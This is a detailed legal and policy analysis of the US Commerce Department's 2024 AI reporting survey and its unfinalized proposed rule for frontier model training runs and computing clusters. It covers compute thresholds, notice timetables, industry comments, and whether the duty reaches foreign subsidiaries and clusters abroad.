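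Mehra also raises the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find sweeping powers in a law that doesn't clearly grant them. The Supreme Court applied it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). She thinks preparing the disclosures could be expensive and might delay products. BIS estimated the total burden of its proposed survey at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if 15 reported. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be small for companies of this size. AI's political importance strengthens the case for applying the doctrine, but a court would have to stretch it to strike down a demand for information that didn't limit what companies could build.

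In court, the administration would probably have won on the number of developers, their clusters and the security of their models, but had more trouble defending its demand for test results with little connection to defense. No judge had to decide these questions. Leading developers had already agreed to some voluntary disclosures, which gave them less reason to sue, and President Trump rescinded the order before BIS finished its rule. Part 702 of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still ends at section 702.6, just before where BIS had proposed to add the AI reporting requirements.

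## What did companies have to report in 2024, and what would the proposed rule have added?

In 2024 a company had to report to BIS on its AI models only if BIS sent it a survey. BIS sent the survey on 26 January 2024 to developers it had chosen, and did not publish their names or answers. A rule BIS proposed that September would have required every US company above certain thresholds to report quarterly without being surveyed, and to list its plans for the next six months. BIS never finalized the rule, so the survey was the only reporting requirement that took effect.

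### The survey of January 2024

President Biden addressed the 2023 order to the Secretary of Commerce, so a developer that trained a large model in November 2023 broke no rule by not reporting it. BIS issued a mandatory questionnaire under section 705 two days before the order's 90-day deadline.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke about the plan at a Hoover Institution event. Companies would have to tell the government about models trained with a significant amount of computing power, and about their safety testing, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). A few days later Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reports that the companies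 had committed to a set of categories for the tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard. Two developers could therefore test for the same danger in different ways, which would have made it hard for BIS to compare their answers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said little more until September, when it described the survey in the Federal Register as covering "companies identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models". The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) concluded only then that a January White House statement had apparently referred to this survey. BIS called it a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

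The description implies two gaps. BIS had to know about a developer before it could send the questions, so it could have missed a company that was quietly planning a large model. The description also doesn't fit a company that held a large cluster but only rented it out, although the 2023 order also covered such companies.

The government has published very little about the companies' answers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) reports that companies had told the department about their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed. The department did not give the number of companies, models or clusters.

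Most of what the government received on large training runs was probably about plans. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the first publicly known model above the threshold of 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, a year after the survey went out (Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025)). Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The red-team results presumably came from models of that size or from larger ones still in training.

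The best evidence of what the BIS survey asked is a comment later sent to the agency by a trade group, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). SIIA asked BIS to revise the benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) it collected to measure a model's general performance, to put less emphasis on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment, and to allow more room for open-ended answers. It also wanted more realistic questions about outside evaluators, who usually advise a company and don't decide whether a model is fit for release. The survey thus seems to have asked about company governance as well as hardware and test scores, partly in a fixed format.

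Thea Kendler, who oversaw export administration at the Commerce Department, told senators in July 2024 that the Defense Production Act let BIS issue "highly confidential and bespoke surveys", and that these informed its use of export controls (Senate Banking Committee, *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security*, 2026). She was describing surveys in general. If the same was true of the AI survey, a developer's answers might have influenced which chips or models BIS later restricted.

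### What would have triggered a notice

BIS proposed to add a section 702.7 to its survey regulations. It would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", chiefly companies organized under US law and their foreign branches. Such a company would have had to notify BIS by email if it was doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations
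- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and network links above 300 gigabits per second

BIS settled two questions about how to measure computing, each of which could change a result by a factor of two. Training consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a third, and BIS counted this as two operations rather than one. It also told companies to state a cluster's speed "without sparsity", which excludes the higher speed some chips reach by skipping calculations when many of the numbers are zero. Chip makers sometimes advertise that higher speed.

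The proposed trigger covered "any AI model", although BIS explained in the preamble that it intended the rule for dual-use foundation models. Under the literal wording, a company training a very large weather model would also have had to send a notice, and would then have received questions that mostly didn't apply. The broad wording is less of a problem than it seems, because a company can't judge how dangerous a model will be before training it.

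The proposed rule defined a cluster differently from the interim definition in the 2023 order. BIS kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second but raised the network speed from the order's 100 gigabits per second, so a cluster with 200-gigabit links would no longer have counted. It also dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center, and required only that they be "transitively connected", meaning that each can reach every other through a chain of links. A company that spread its chips over several neighboring buildings would have escaped the order's definition but fallen under the new one. The change was sensible, because training depends on how fast the machines can exchange data.

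BIS left out models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, for which the order had set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, and planned to cover them in a separate survey. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent of that speed, reach 10^23 operations in about three days. A university or a small biotechnology company could manage that, so including these models would have made it harder for BIS to maintain that its rule affected only large technology companies.

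### From a notice to a full answer

Notices would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each would have had to cover the following six months, so any plan made early enough would have appeared in two consecutive notices.

The notice could be brief because BIS would follow up with questions about the details, which the company had 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company had 14 days to send a corrected version, and another 14 if that was still incomplete. If BIS only wanted something clarified, the company had seven days to respond but could ask for more time. BIS did not set itself a deadline for sending the questions.

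The questions had to cover four subjects. Three of them, training plans, model weights and red-team tests, came almost word for word from the 2023 order. The fourth was an open-ended category covering any other information about safety and reliability, or about activities or risks of concern to national security. BIS added that its questions might go beyond the four subjects, so a company could not have known in advance how much it would have to report. None of the four expressly includes the location of a cluster, which the 2023 order had required holders to report. BIS could have asked for the location, and the order gave it strong reason to, but the regulation would not have guaranteed that the government learned it.

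A company that had answered the January survey had to report only additions and changes. If a company sent a notice and then stopped training large models, it had to confirm to BIS in each of the next seven quarters that it had no such activities. After that, it did not have to report again until it had something new to report.

In January 2024, BIS had to find the developers it surveyed. The proposed rule's main addition was section 702.7, which would have required each developer to recognize that it was above a threshold and tell BIS. BIS would also have learned when a company left the field, which a single survey can't show.

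### An example: one training run in Texas

Suppose the rule had taken effect and a US company decided to train a model in Texas with 2 × 10^26 operations. The company has arranged to take over a finished cluster with a theoretical speed just above 10^20 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip when BIS wrote the proposal, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so the cluster would need about 100,000 chips of that kind. Such a cluster costs three to five billion dollars and draws about 130 to 180 megawatts, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

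If the company gets 40 percent of the theoretical speed, or 4 × 10^19 operations per second, a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations takes five million seconds, or about 58 days. The company takes over the cluster on 1 September and starts training on 1 October. In the table, the dates on which BIS writes to the company are assumptions, and the company's deadlines follow from the proposed rule.

| Date | Event |
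|---|---|
| 15 January | The company has nothing to report, because both events are more than six months away |
| 15 April | First notice, listing the cluster and the training run |
| 1 May | BIS sends its questions |
| 31 May | Answers due |
| 10 June | BIS tells the company that an answer is incomplete |
| 24 June | Corrected answer due |
| 1 July | BIS asks for a clarification |
| 8 July | Clarification due |
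| 15 July | Second notice, with both events still ahead |
| 1 September | The company takes over the cluster |
| 1 October | Training begins |
| 15 October | Third notice, with the run about a quarter complete |
| 29 October | The run passes 10^26 operations |
| 27 November | Training ends |
| 15 January | Fourth notice, covering the quarter in which the run took place |

BIS would have learned of the run five and a half months before it began, and more than six months before it crossed the threshold. If the company had built the cluster itself, it would have had to report even earlier, since "developing" a cluster presumably includes construction. If it then trained nothing else of this size, it would have sent its seven confirmations from April of the second year to October of the third, the last almost two years after the training ended.

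The timetable works less well for a company that already has its cluster. If it decides on 20 April to begin the same run on 1 May, the latest notice date has just passed. The training ends on 27 June, and BIS first hears of the model on 15 July. Companies usually plan such expensive projects further ahead, but the proposal did not require them to wait for the next notice, or for a reply from BIS, before they started.

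Test results could also have come too late for the purpose Buchanan described. Suppose the Texas company tests its model for two months after training and releases it on 27 January. It sends the notice of 15 January, BIS replies with questions on 1 February, and the answers are due on 3 March, five weeks after the release. BIS might have received some early results in the previous round, but it tied the reports to the calendar and to training. A developer could release a model at any point in the reporting cycle.

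### How many companies, and how much work

BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and described them as technology companies with ample resources. It expected reporting to take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours a quarter, roughly two weeks of one person's time.

This is far more than BIS asks of other industries. In *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, it estimates that an ordinary industrial survey takes 11 hours on average. So the agency recognized that its request to AI developers was unusual. It is unclear whether BIS had asked the companies how long the January survey took them.

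### What commenters wanted changed

BIS took comments until 11 October 2024 and asked in particular about how often companies should file notices, how the data should be stored, and the thresholds. It never issued a final rule, so it published no replies to the comments. The proposal's wording addresses some of the objections, and commenters who wanted a stricter rule answered others.

**Frequency.** Industry groups mostly accepted the idea of reporting but objected to doing it every quarter. SIIA preferred reports once or twice a year, as did another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024). CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions and argued that BIS would struggle to review so much material so often. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports only.

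BIS had defended the quarterly schedule as a way to get timely information while letting companies plan for fixed dates. The Texas example supports BIS's position over the Chamber's. If companies filed one notice each January covering the next six months, a company could plan a 58-day run for August and September, and BIS would not hear about it until the following January, when the model might already be on sale. Two notices a year would be a reasonable compromise, since each would cover the period until the next, but a plan that changed shortly after a notice could go unreported for almost six months.

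The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, thought quarterly reports were too slow. In the institute's comment to BIS, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) asked that companies report unforeseen dangerous capabilities within one week of discovering them. He argued that progress in AI is uneven and that an important development might take only days. A one-week deadline would have closed the gap between testing and release better than any change to the regular reporting schedule. But it is hard to decide what counts as unforeseen, because developers expect each new model to be better than the last at most things, including some dangerous ones.

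All three industry groups said the 333-hour burden estimate was too low, but none offered its own figure. The Chamber gave the most concrete reason. A company would need to coordinate its lawyers with the staff who run its computers, build and test its models, and forecast customers' demand for computing. This argument is convincing but limited, and the 30-day deadline would have made the coordination harder. SIIA also worried about start-ups, but *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the cost of a leading training program in 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and a start-up with anything like that budget could afford the reporting.

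The groups had a stronger case when they asked what a company must do about a cluster it has already reported and still uses, which one more sentence in the rule would have made clear. CCIA suggested a short statement that the cluster was still in operation. This was close to BIS's own preamble, which said a company without changes could make "a simple notification". But the proposed text required a notice only when a company acquired, developed or came into possession of a cluster, not when it continued to own one, whereas the 2023 order covered anyone who "possesses" a large cluster.

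**Data security.** SIIA objected to the use of email. It described sending an encrypted attachment in one message and the password in another, which does not protect the attachment if an intruder can read the inbox. The recent hack of Commerce Department email showed that the risk was real. SIIA recommended an isolated system with strict access controls, perhaps modeled on a portal that the government's cybersecurity agency uses to collect statements from software makers.

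BIS had required email only for the notices and confirmations, which could be short. It intended to prescribe the form of the detailed answers in separate instructions, so it could still choose a safer method for them. Even so, a notice would have revealed that a company was about to train a very large model, which a competitor would want to know.

The industry groups also wanted BIS to state that the public could not obtain the reports under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). BIS had already promised to treat the reports as confidential under section 705, but it had not mentioned FOIA.

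SIIA and CCIA urged BIS to collect as little as possible, while Chaudhry wanted it to collect much more. He asked for the raw data from red-team tests, including the odd results that testers sometimes discard. He pointed out that companies tend to report averages, which can hide the rare case in which a model gives real help with a biological weapon. He also asked for anonymous profiles of the testers, covering their expertise and any financial ties to the developer, since a test by people who know little biology can make a model look safer than it is. His argument about averages is good, but the raw data would include the prompts and answers that an attacker would want, and BIS was hardly ready to hold that data when it could not yet say how it would store summaries. His fallback, a report of the range and distribution of the results, would have given BIS most of the benefit with less risk.

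In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) criticized the use of computing thresholds to decide which models to cover. BIS had no better measure that a company could apply before training, and it promised to update the thresholds as the technology changed.

The trade groups SIIA and CCIA were content with the thresholds but wanted all companies to count training compute in the same way. Both recommended the method that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had worked out after the January survey. CCIA also said the definition of a training run was unclear and asked for a list of the activities it excluded.

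That criticism was justified, because BIS counted both pre-training and fine-tuning as training but did not say whether to add them together. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model and 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune it. The developer has to report if these count as a single run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but not if they count as two runs, since neither reaches the threshold. The question has become more important since 2024 because developers now put much more of their computing into the later stages of training.

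### How many models are above the threshold now

When BIS made its proposal, it said that 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". That is no longer true. An Epoch AI list running to about mid-2025 has two models estimated to exceed that threshold: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The estimate for Claude is speculative, as many developers don't publish how much computing they use.

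In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 10 such models by 2026 and around 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range from 10 to 80. Hardware developments since then make the middle of that range believable. *Sovereign by necessity?*, published in August 2026, calls a cluster of 100,000 chips the working unit of frontier computing, and the cluster in the Texas example, which is that size, passes 10^26 operations in 29 days. About 30 models is therefore a fair but uncertain estimate for the end of 2026.

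The number of reports under the BIS rule would have differed from Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI includes foreign developers, most of whom the rule would not have covered, and leaves out models that their developers never made public, which the rule would have covered. It also counts a model only once, however many fine-tuned versions follow, while BIS might have wanted a report on a version whose fine-tuning was large enough on its own.

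## Did the duty follow a US developer to a cluster in another country?

The rule BIS proposed in September 2024 would have required US companies and their foreign branches to report large training runs, whether in Texas or Norway. A subsidiary organized under foreign law would not have had to report, and it is unclear whether its American parent would have had to report instead.

BIS expressly included foreign branches. The other answers are inferences from the wording, since BIS never finalized the rule and no court interpreted it.

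### Companies and locations in the 2023 order

The Biden administration's order required "companies" to report training runs, and companies, individuals and other organizations to report clusters. It limited neither duty to American companies or to machines in the United States. A few paragraphs later, the cloud rule uses and defines the terms "United States IaaS Providers" and "foreign person", so the drafters specified nationality there but not for developers.

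The order's drafters may have wanted to include any company that US law could reach, or they may have assumed that a law about American industry concerns American companies. BIS read the order as applying to American companies. It wrote in the Federal Register that it would collect information from "U.S. companies", and it described its covered persons as all the "U.S. persons" subject to the order's reporting requirements. It did not limit where those companies trained.

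The order also required holders of large clusters to report where the clusters were. This is weak evidence that the drafters were thinking of foreign clusters, because officials would also want to know whether a cluster was in Texas or Ohio. But the requirement fits a duty that applies abroad better than one limited to the United States.

The only duty that took effect was the survey of January 2024, which came under the general survey regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The bureau's *Industrial Base Surveys* lists several grounds for excusing a company, and having facilities abroad is not one of them. The closest covers recipients with "no physical presence in the United States of any kind", so a developer with American offices could not use it. A US developer that received the survey therefore had to answer any question about its foreign clusters, unless BIS decided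 that answering was impractical. BIS surveys typically have a section on facility locations, but the AI questionnaire isn't public, so it is unclear whether it had one.

### Who was a covered U.S. person

The 2024 proposal covered US citizens, lawful permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and entities organized under US law, "including foreign branches". BIS defined the United States as the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories, including Puerto Rico and Guam, but that definition affects only who has to report. Those covered would have had to report "any AI model training run" above the threshold and the acquisition of a large enough cluster, and the proposal didn't specify a location for either. BIS could have excluded clusters in other countries, such as Norway, by adding "in the United States" to either activity.

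Whether a company was a covered U.S. person depended on the law under which it was organized. A Delaware corporation developing AI would have had to report even if its owners were Norwegian and its managers were in Oslo. If a developer was a Cayman Islands corporation with American managers in San Francisco, its staff there would have been covered U.S. persons, but the company would not. BIS's export controls on advanced chips avoid this problem for Chinese companies because they depend on where the companies and their ultimate parents are headquartered.

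Location counted only for individuals, so a Norwegian company with its own data center and office in Texas would itself have had no duty to report. This would have been a strange result for a rule about American industry, and BIS could have avoided it by dropping the word "individual" from the definition.

### Six ways to train in Norway

Suppose a developer wants to train a model in Norway using 2 × 10^26 operations, on a cluster above the BIS threshold. The table shows who would have had to report under the proposal.

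| Arrangement | The training run | The cluster |
|---|---|---|
| A Delaware company uses its own cluster | The company reports | The company reports |
| A Delaware company rents from a Norwegian cloud company | The company reports | Unclear, depending on the company's control over the machines |
| The Delaware company works through its Norwegian branch | The company reports | The company reports |
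| A wholly owned Norwegian subsidiary trains the model by itself | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| The subsidiary trains the model under the direction of people in the US or US citizens | The parent probably reports if its own employees direct the run, otherwise unclear | Probably no report, unless the parent acquired the cluster itself |
| A Norwegian company has no US owners, staff or business | No report | No report |

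The simplest case is the company's own cluster, because the Delaware company is a covered U.S. person, acquires the cluster and conducts the run. BIS would have learned of the acquisition and the run up to six months ahead. It might not have learned that they were in Norway, because the proposal did not guarantee that a company would have to give the location.

A company that rented a cluster would still have had to report the run, since the duty fell on whoever conducted it and not on the owner of the machines. Whether it also had to report the cluster is less clear. BIS required a report on "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, and the last phrase presumably covers control without ownership. A company that has a whole cluster to itself for a year is in a similar position to a tenant, who possesses an apartment that the landlord owns. But the cloud company still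 controls access to the building, maintains the machines and can switch them off. A customer with only a share of a larger cluster has an even weaker claim to possess it.

Whether the customer possesses the cluster matters mainly for shorter rentals, because BIS would learn of a training run above the threshold anyway. A cluster that can perform 10^20 operations per second, running at 40 percent of that speed for three weeks, performs about 7.3 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. The Norwegian cloud company isn't a covered U.S. person, so BIS would learn of the cluster only if the customer possesses it. The rule is probably best read as treating exclusive control for a long period as possession, but BIS should have written this into the rule.

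A branch can buy chips or sign contracts only in the company's name, so the Delaware company would probably have had to report its branch's training even without the words "including foreign branches". Without them, though, a company might have argued that its Norwegian branch was a Norwegian entity, since many countries register foreign companies' branches and tax them separately.

BIS named branches but not subsidiaries, and courts often infer from such a list that the drafter meant to exclude what it did not name. On that reading, the parent would have had to report only what it did itself. If a subsidiary bought the cluster, hired the staff and trained the model by itself, the parent would have done nothing that triggered a notice.

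When a foreign subsidiary trains a model under its US parent's direction, whether the duty applies depends on what "conducting" a run means. BIS defined "training run", "model weights" and "company", but not "conducting". A parent could supply the money, the design, the data, the code or the staff, and the proposal gives no test for which of these is enough.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about a polluted chemical plant in Michigan. It held that a parent company is liable as a plant's operator if it operates the plant itself, such as when its own employee manages the plant on its behalf, but not merely because it controls the subsidiary that owns the plant. Courts presume that officers who serve both companies act for the subsidiary when they make its decisions. By this reasoning, a US parent conducts a training run if its own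 researchers in California choose the data, start the run and monitor it, but not if it only approves the subsidiary's budget. *Bestfoods* interpreted a pollution law, so a court would not have had to follow it in a case about AI reporting.

BIS's explanation of the proposal also gives some support to a broader reading. In its request for comments, BIS described the reportable activities as "developing, or having the intent to develop" a large model or cluster, and the 2023 order also uses "developing". A parent that designs a model and writes the training code is developing it in any ordinary sense, even if technicians in Norway start the run. But the binding text would have used "conducting", and a company could reasonably have relied on that narrower word.

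The proposal's definition of a covered U.S. person also included individuals, such as an American engineer in Oslo or a Norwegian engineer working from San Francisco. Read literally, the proposal could have required either of them to email BIS about an employer's training run, even if the employer had no American owners. BIS is very unlikely to have intended this, since it expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, and the 2023 order placed the duty to report training on companies alone, mentioning individuals only for clusters. A court would probably have held that the employer conducts the run. But under that reading, nobody would have had to report if the employer was a foreign subsidiary.

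A Norwegian company with no US link is outside the definition. The word "companies" in the 2023 order would literally include it, but BIS did not read the order that way and could not have enforced a reporting requirement against it.

### The gap between a branch and a subsidiary

The law has good reasons to distinguish branches from subsidiaries when deciding who must pay a debt. A parent generally risks only the money it has put into a subsidiary and does not own the subsidiary's property. These reasons have little to do with how dangerous a model is. Even if the same researchers trained the same model on the same machines, the reporting duty could depend on which company had signed the contracts.

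For a developer to avoid reporting, the subsidiary would have had to actually conduct the run, which would be hard for a company whose researchers mostly work in California. The developer would also have had to give the subsidiary its code and methods, and perhaps ownership of the finished model. A company might do this for tax or employment reasons, or because the host country wants a local company to run the data center. So some runs could have gone unreported even though nobody had set out to hide them.

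BIS also had other ways to learn about a subsidiary. Once a parent had sent a notice about any large run of its own, BIS could have asked who owned and held the weights of "any dual-use foundation models", a phrase that isn't limited to the run in the notice. BIS could also have sent the parent an ordinary survey. In its 2015 survey rule in the Federal Register, BIS said it may request information about "a corporation as a whole" or about particular units. The quoted phrase may not cover separate subsidiaries, but section 705 allows BIS to demand any relevant records the parent holds. The gap was therefore most serious for a developer that did all its large training through foreign subsidiaries and that BIS had no reason to suspect.

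BIS did not explain in the proposal why it left subsidiaries out. It had also excluded them from the cloud rule, at the industry's request. One argument for excluding them is that a foreign subsidiary may have local shareholders and must follow local secrecy laws, which could conflict with an American demand for information. This is a good reason not to send the subsidiary a questionnaire, but a weaker one for not asking the parent what it already knows.

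### How the Treasury Department covered subsidiaries

The U.S. Treasury solved the same problem in its *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, a rule that took effect on 2 January 2025. It prohibits some American investments in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI, and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others. For AI, the amount of computing is again one of the triggers. An investor generally has to notify the Treasury if the Chinese company develops a system trained with more than 10^23 operations, and may not invest if the figure is above 10^25.

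The Treasury Department's definition of a US person also includes foreign branches but not foreign subsidiaries. However, the department added a second term, "controlled foreign entity", for a foreign company whose parent is a US person. The US person must notify the department of the entity's investments as if they were its own, and must take "all reasonable steps" to stop the entity from making prohibited investments. The department considers whether the parent has used its shareholder rights, trained staff and audited internal controls, among other things. The duty to notify was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026.

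U.S. Treasury (2024) counts a company as a parent if it holds more than half of the votes in another company or more than half of the voting power on its board. The test also covers indirect ownership. If a US developer owns 60 percent of an Irish company that owns 60 percent of a Norwegian one, the developer's financial share of the Norwegian company is only 36 percent. But because the developer controls the Irish company, the department attributes the full 60 percent to the developer, and both companies are controlled foreign entities. If the developer owned exactly half of the Irish company, the department would attribute only 30 percent of the Norwegian one to the developer, and neither company would count. An AI reporting rule with the same test would therefore not have covered a joint venture owned equally by a US developer and a foreign partner.

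The department also prohibits US persons from "knowingly directing" a foreign company to make an investment that would be illegal for an American. This applies to officers, directors and others with executive responsibilities who use their authority to order or approve the investment, but not to those who recuse themselves from the decision. A similar test would have helped BIS with training runs under American direction, because it would have covered an executive in California who approves a run in Norway but not an engineer who only works on it.

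BIS could have closed most of the gap with one more sentence requiring covered U.S. persons to report the activities of foreign companies they control. It had a model in the Treasury Department's draft rule, published in July 2024, two months before the BIS proposal. Treasury relied on the emergency economic powers law, which deals with foreign threats, so its rule doesn't prove that section 705 would support the same approach. But it does show that a department can put the duty on an American parent without putting it on the foreign subsidiary.

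### Does the Defense Production Act apply abroad?

A BIS rule could reach no further than section 705. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Act do not limit the term "person" by nationality. According to the section 705 text in the U.S. Code, if a person refuses to obey a subpoena, the government can go to a federal court in any district where that person "is found or resides or transacts business". A developer with headquarters in California meets this test wherever its computers are. A foreign company that does business in California may meet it too, but one without any US link does not.

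BIS seems to have thought that section 705 could sometimes reach foreign companies. Under its regulations, it may, but need not, excuse a survey recipient that has no physical presence in the United States. If the statute never reached such companies, BIS would not have needed the exemption. This is again an inference from the wording, and a court could see the exemption as simple caution.

#### The presumption against applying US law abroad

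The Supreme Court presumes that a US law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors sued an Australian bank over shares they bought in Australia, alleging fraud at the bank's subsidiary in Florida. The Court held that the main US provision on securities fraud did not cover their purchases. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Court set out a two-step test. A court first looks for a clear sign that Congress meant the law to apply abroad. If it finds none, it identifies the law's "focus" and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

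Section 705 would probably fail the first step. Its broadest words are "any person", and the Court held in *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013) that general terms such as "any" do not overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality. The developer's being American would not be enough either. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), the Court refused to apply the law on employment discrimination to a US citizen working in Saudi Arabia for a Delaware corporation. Congress then amended that law to protect Americans working abroad for US employers and for foreign companies those employers control, but it has not amended section 705 in this way.

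The government has a much better argument at the second step. Section 705 is about giving information to the government and does not regulate training. BIS would have sent its questions to the developer's American headquarters, where executives know what the company is planning, and the company would have sent its answers to Washington. Only the activity described in the answers would have been abroad. The enforcement provisions fit this view, since the government can prosecute a violation in any district where a "failure to act" occurred. If a company does not answer, the failure presumably occurs where it should have prepared the answer. The company does not have to bring its foreign records to the United States if it gives the government a certified copy.

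In 2016, a federal appeals court read a different law more narrowly when Microsoft challenged a warrant for a customer's emails on a server in Dublin. The court held that the law on stored messages focused on users' privacy, and that the invasion of privacy would take place in Ireland, even though Microsoft could retrieve the messages from the United States. Congress changed the law in 2018, before the Supreme Court decided the case. A developer resisting a BIS survey could have cited the Microsoft decision, but the comparison is weak because BIS wanted the developer's own plans and test results, not a customer's private messages.

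The argument about focus also works for a subsidiary if BIS asks the American parent for information the parent already has. It is weaker if BIS writes to the subsidiary in Oslo, because the company, its records and the people who would have to answer are all in Norway.

#### A country's power over its own nationals

Under an older principle, a country may give orders to its own nationals wherever they are. Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive, was living in Paris when he ignored two subpoenas to testify at criminal trials in Washington. A court fined him $30,000 for each, and the Supreme Court upheld the fines in *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), reasoning that he still had the obligations of a citizen while he lived in France. The case also concerned supplying information, which makes it closer to the AI reports than most cases on conduct abroad.

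*Blackmer* supports the view that Congress may require a Delaware company to report on its work in Norway, but it does not prove that Congress did so in section 705. The law behind the subpoenas expressly covered Americans abroad, and the Court noted that whether a law applies to citizens overseas is a matter "of construction, not of legislative power". A developer could therefore accept *Blackmer* and still argue that section 705 lacks the words needed to cover work abroad.

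The government could reply that it was not asking anyone to do anything in Norway. It could cite *Blackmer* to show that its demand was compatible with international law, and use the argument about focus to show that Congress had authorized it. It could add that a study of American companies' capabilities would be badly incomplete if a company could remove a model from the study by moving the computers. Together, these arguments are fairly strong for a US company and its branches, but they do not extend to a Norwegian subsidiary, which is a national of Norway. BIS's distinction between branches and subsidiaries therefore has a legal rationale, even though it makes little sense as a way to find dangerous models.

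#### Is a foreign cluster part of the US industrial base?

A developer could also have objected that section 705 authorizes studies of the "United States industrial base", and that a data center in Norway isn't part of it. The Act's definitions give this argument some support. They define the "domestic industrial base" as domestic sources that supply, or could reasonably be expected to supply, national defense needs. A domestic source generally has to do almost all of its research, development and production for the relevant government contract in the United States or Canada. Since 2023, work in Australia or the United Kingdom can also count, but only for Title III funding and when suppliers in the United States and Canada cannot fully meet the need.

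By this definition, the domestic industrial base could include a cluster in Alberta but not one in Norway. But in section 705 Congress instead wrote "United States industrial base", which the U.S. Code does not define for the Act, and a court might conclude that this term means something different. The definition of a domestic source is also tied to government contracts for critical components and technologies, so it is a poor fit for a developer without such a contract. Finally, section 705 lets the President demand information for purposes besides industry studies.

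Even if the industrial base stops at the border, the government can hardly assess it without asking about things abroad. Surveys by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already do this. COGR, an association of research universities, describes a mandatory survey of the civil space industry that BIS conducted for NASA under the Act and that included questions about "foreign dependencies". BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes another assessment of how companies directly and indirectly obtain older types of chips, which could hardly leave out foreign factories. A US developer that relies on a cluster in Norway has a foreign dependency of the same kind.

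The reasons BIS gave for the AI reports also had little to do with where the computers were. BIS wanted to ensure that models produced by US companies would be available to the American defense industry. A company can quickly bring home a model trained abroad. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can send from Norway to Virginia in under half an hour. But until the company has copied the weights home, a power cut or a decision by the Norwegian government could keep the model from American users, so the US government would want to know about both the model and that risk.

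The definition of a domestic source even gives the government a reason to ask where a developer trains its models, because it would need to know this to decide whether the developer qualifies. A Delaware company with its headquarters in California might not be a domestic source for a defense contract if it trained all its models in Norway.

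## What would the two rules have covered together, and could the reports have been checked?

Under the two rules together, the US government would have learned about nearly every large training run by an American company and many foreign runs on rented American machines. But the rules covered different developers, so BIS would rarely have received two reports on the same run. If a US developer trained a model on a foreign company's machines abroad, BIS would have had only the developer's own account of the run.

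### Who would have reported each training run

The table assumes that BIS had adopted both proposals unchanged, with the 2023 order's threshold for the cloud reports, and that a developer trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. A US developer is a company organized under US law, acting directly or through a branch. A foreign developer is a company organized under foreign law, with no US subsidiary involved. In the table, "Developer" means a report under the 2024 proposal, and "cloud" means a report under the cloud know-your-customer rule.

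| Where the developer trains the model | US developer | Foreign developer |
|---|---|---|
| Its own cluster in the United States | Developer | No report |
| Its own cluster abroad | Developer | No report |
| A US cloud company's cluster in the United States | Developer | Cloud |
| A US cloud company's cluster abroad | Developer | Cloud, unless the provider is a foreign subsidiary |
| A foreign cloud company's cluster in the United States | Developer | Probably cloud |
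| A foreign cloud company's cluster abroad | Developer | No report, unless the cloud company resells a US provider's capacity |

A single training run would have produced two reports only if the arrangement mixed US and foreign parties. If a Delaware developer trained a model on Microsoft's machines for a Norwegian customer, the developer would have had to report, and so would Microsoft if it knew about the customer. The same could have happened if a US parent's staff ran the training while a Norwegian subsidiary signed the rental contract.

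All the cells without a report are for foreign developers. Two of them cover machines abroad that no American company owns or rents out. In those cases, the United States has little basis for demanding a report and few ways to enforce the demand, so it would have had to rely on the other country's government.

The remaining cell is harder to justify, because neither rule covered a Norwegian company with its own machines in Texas. The company would probably have set up an American subsidiary to buy land and electricity, though, and that subsidiary would at least have had to report the cluster.

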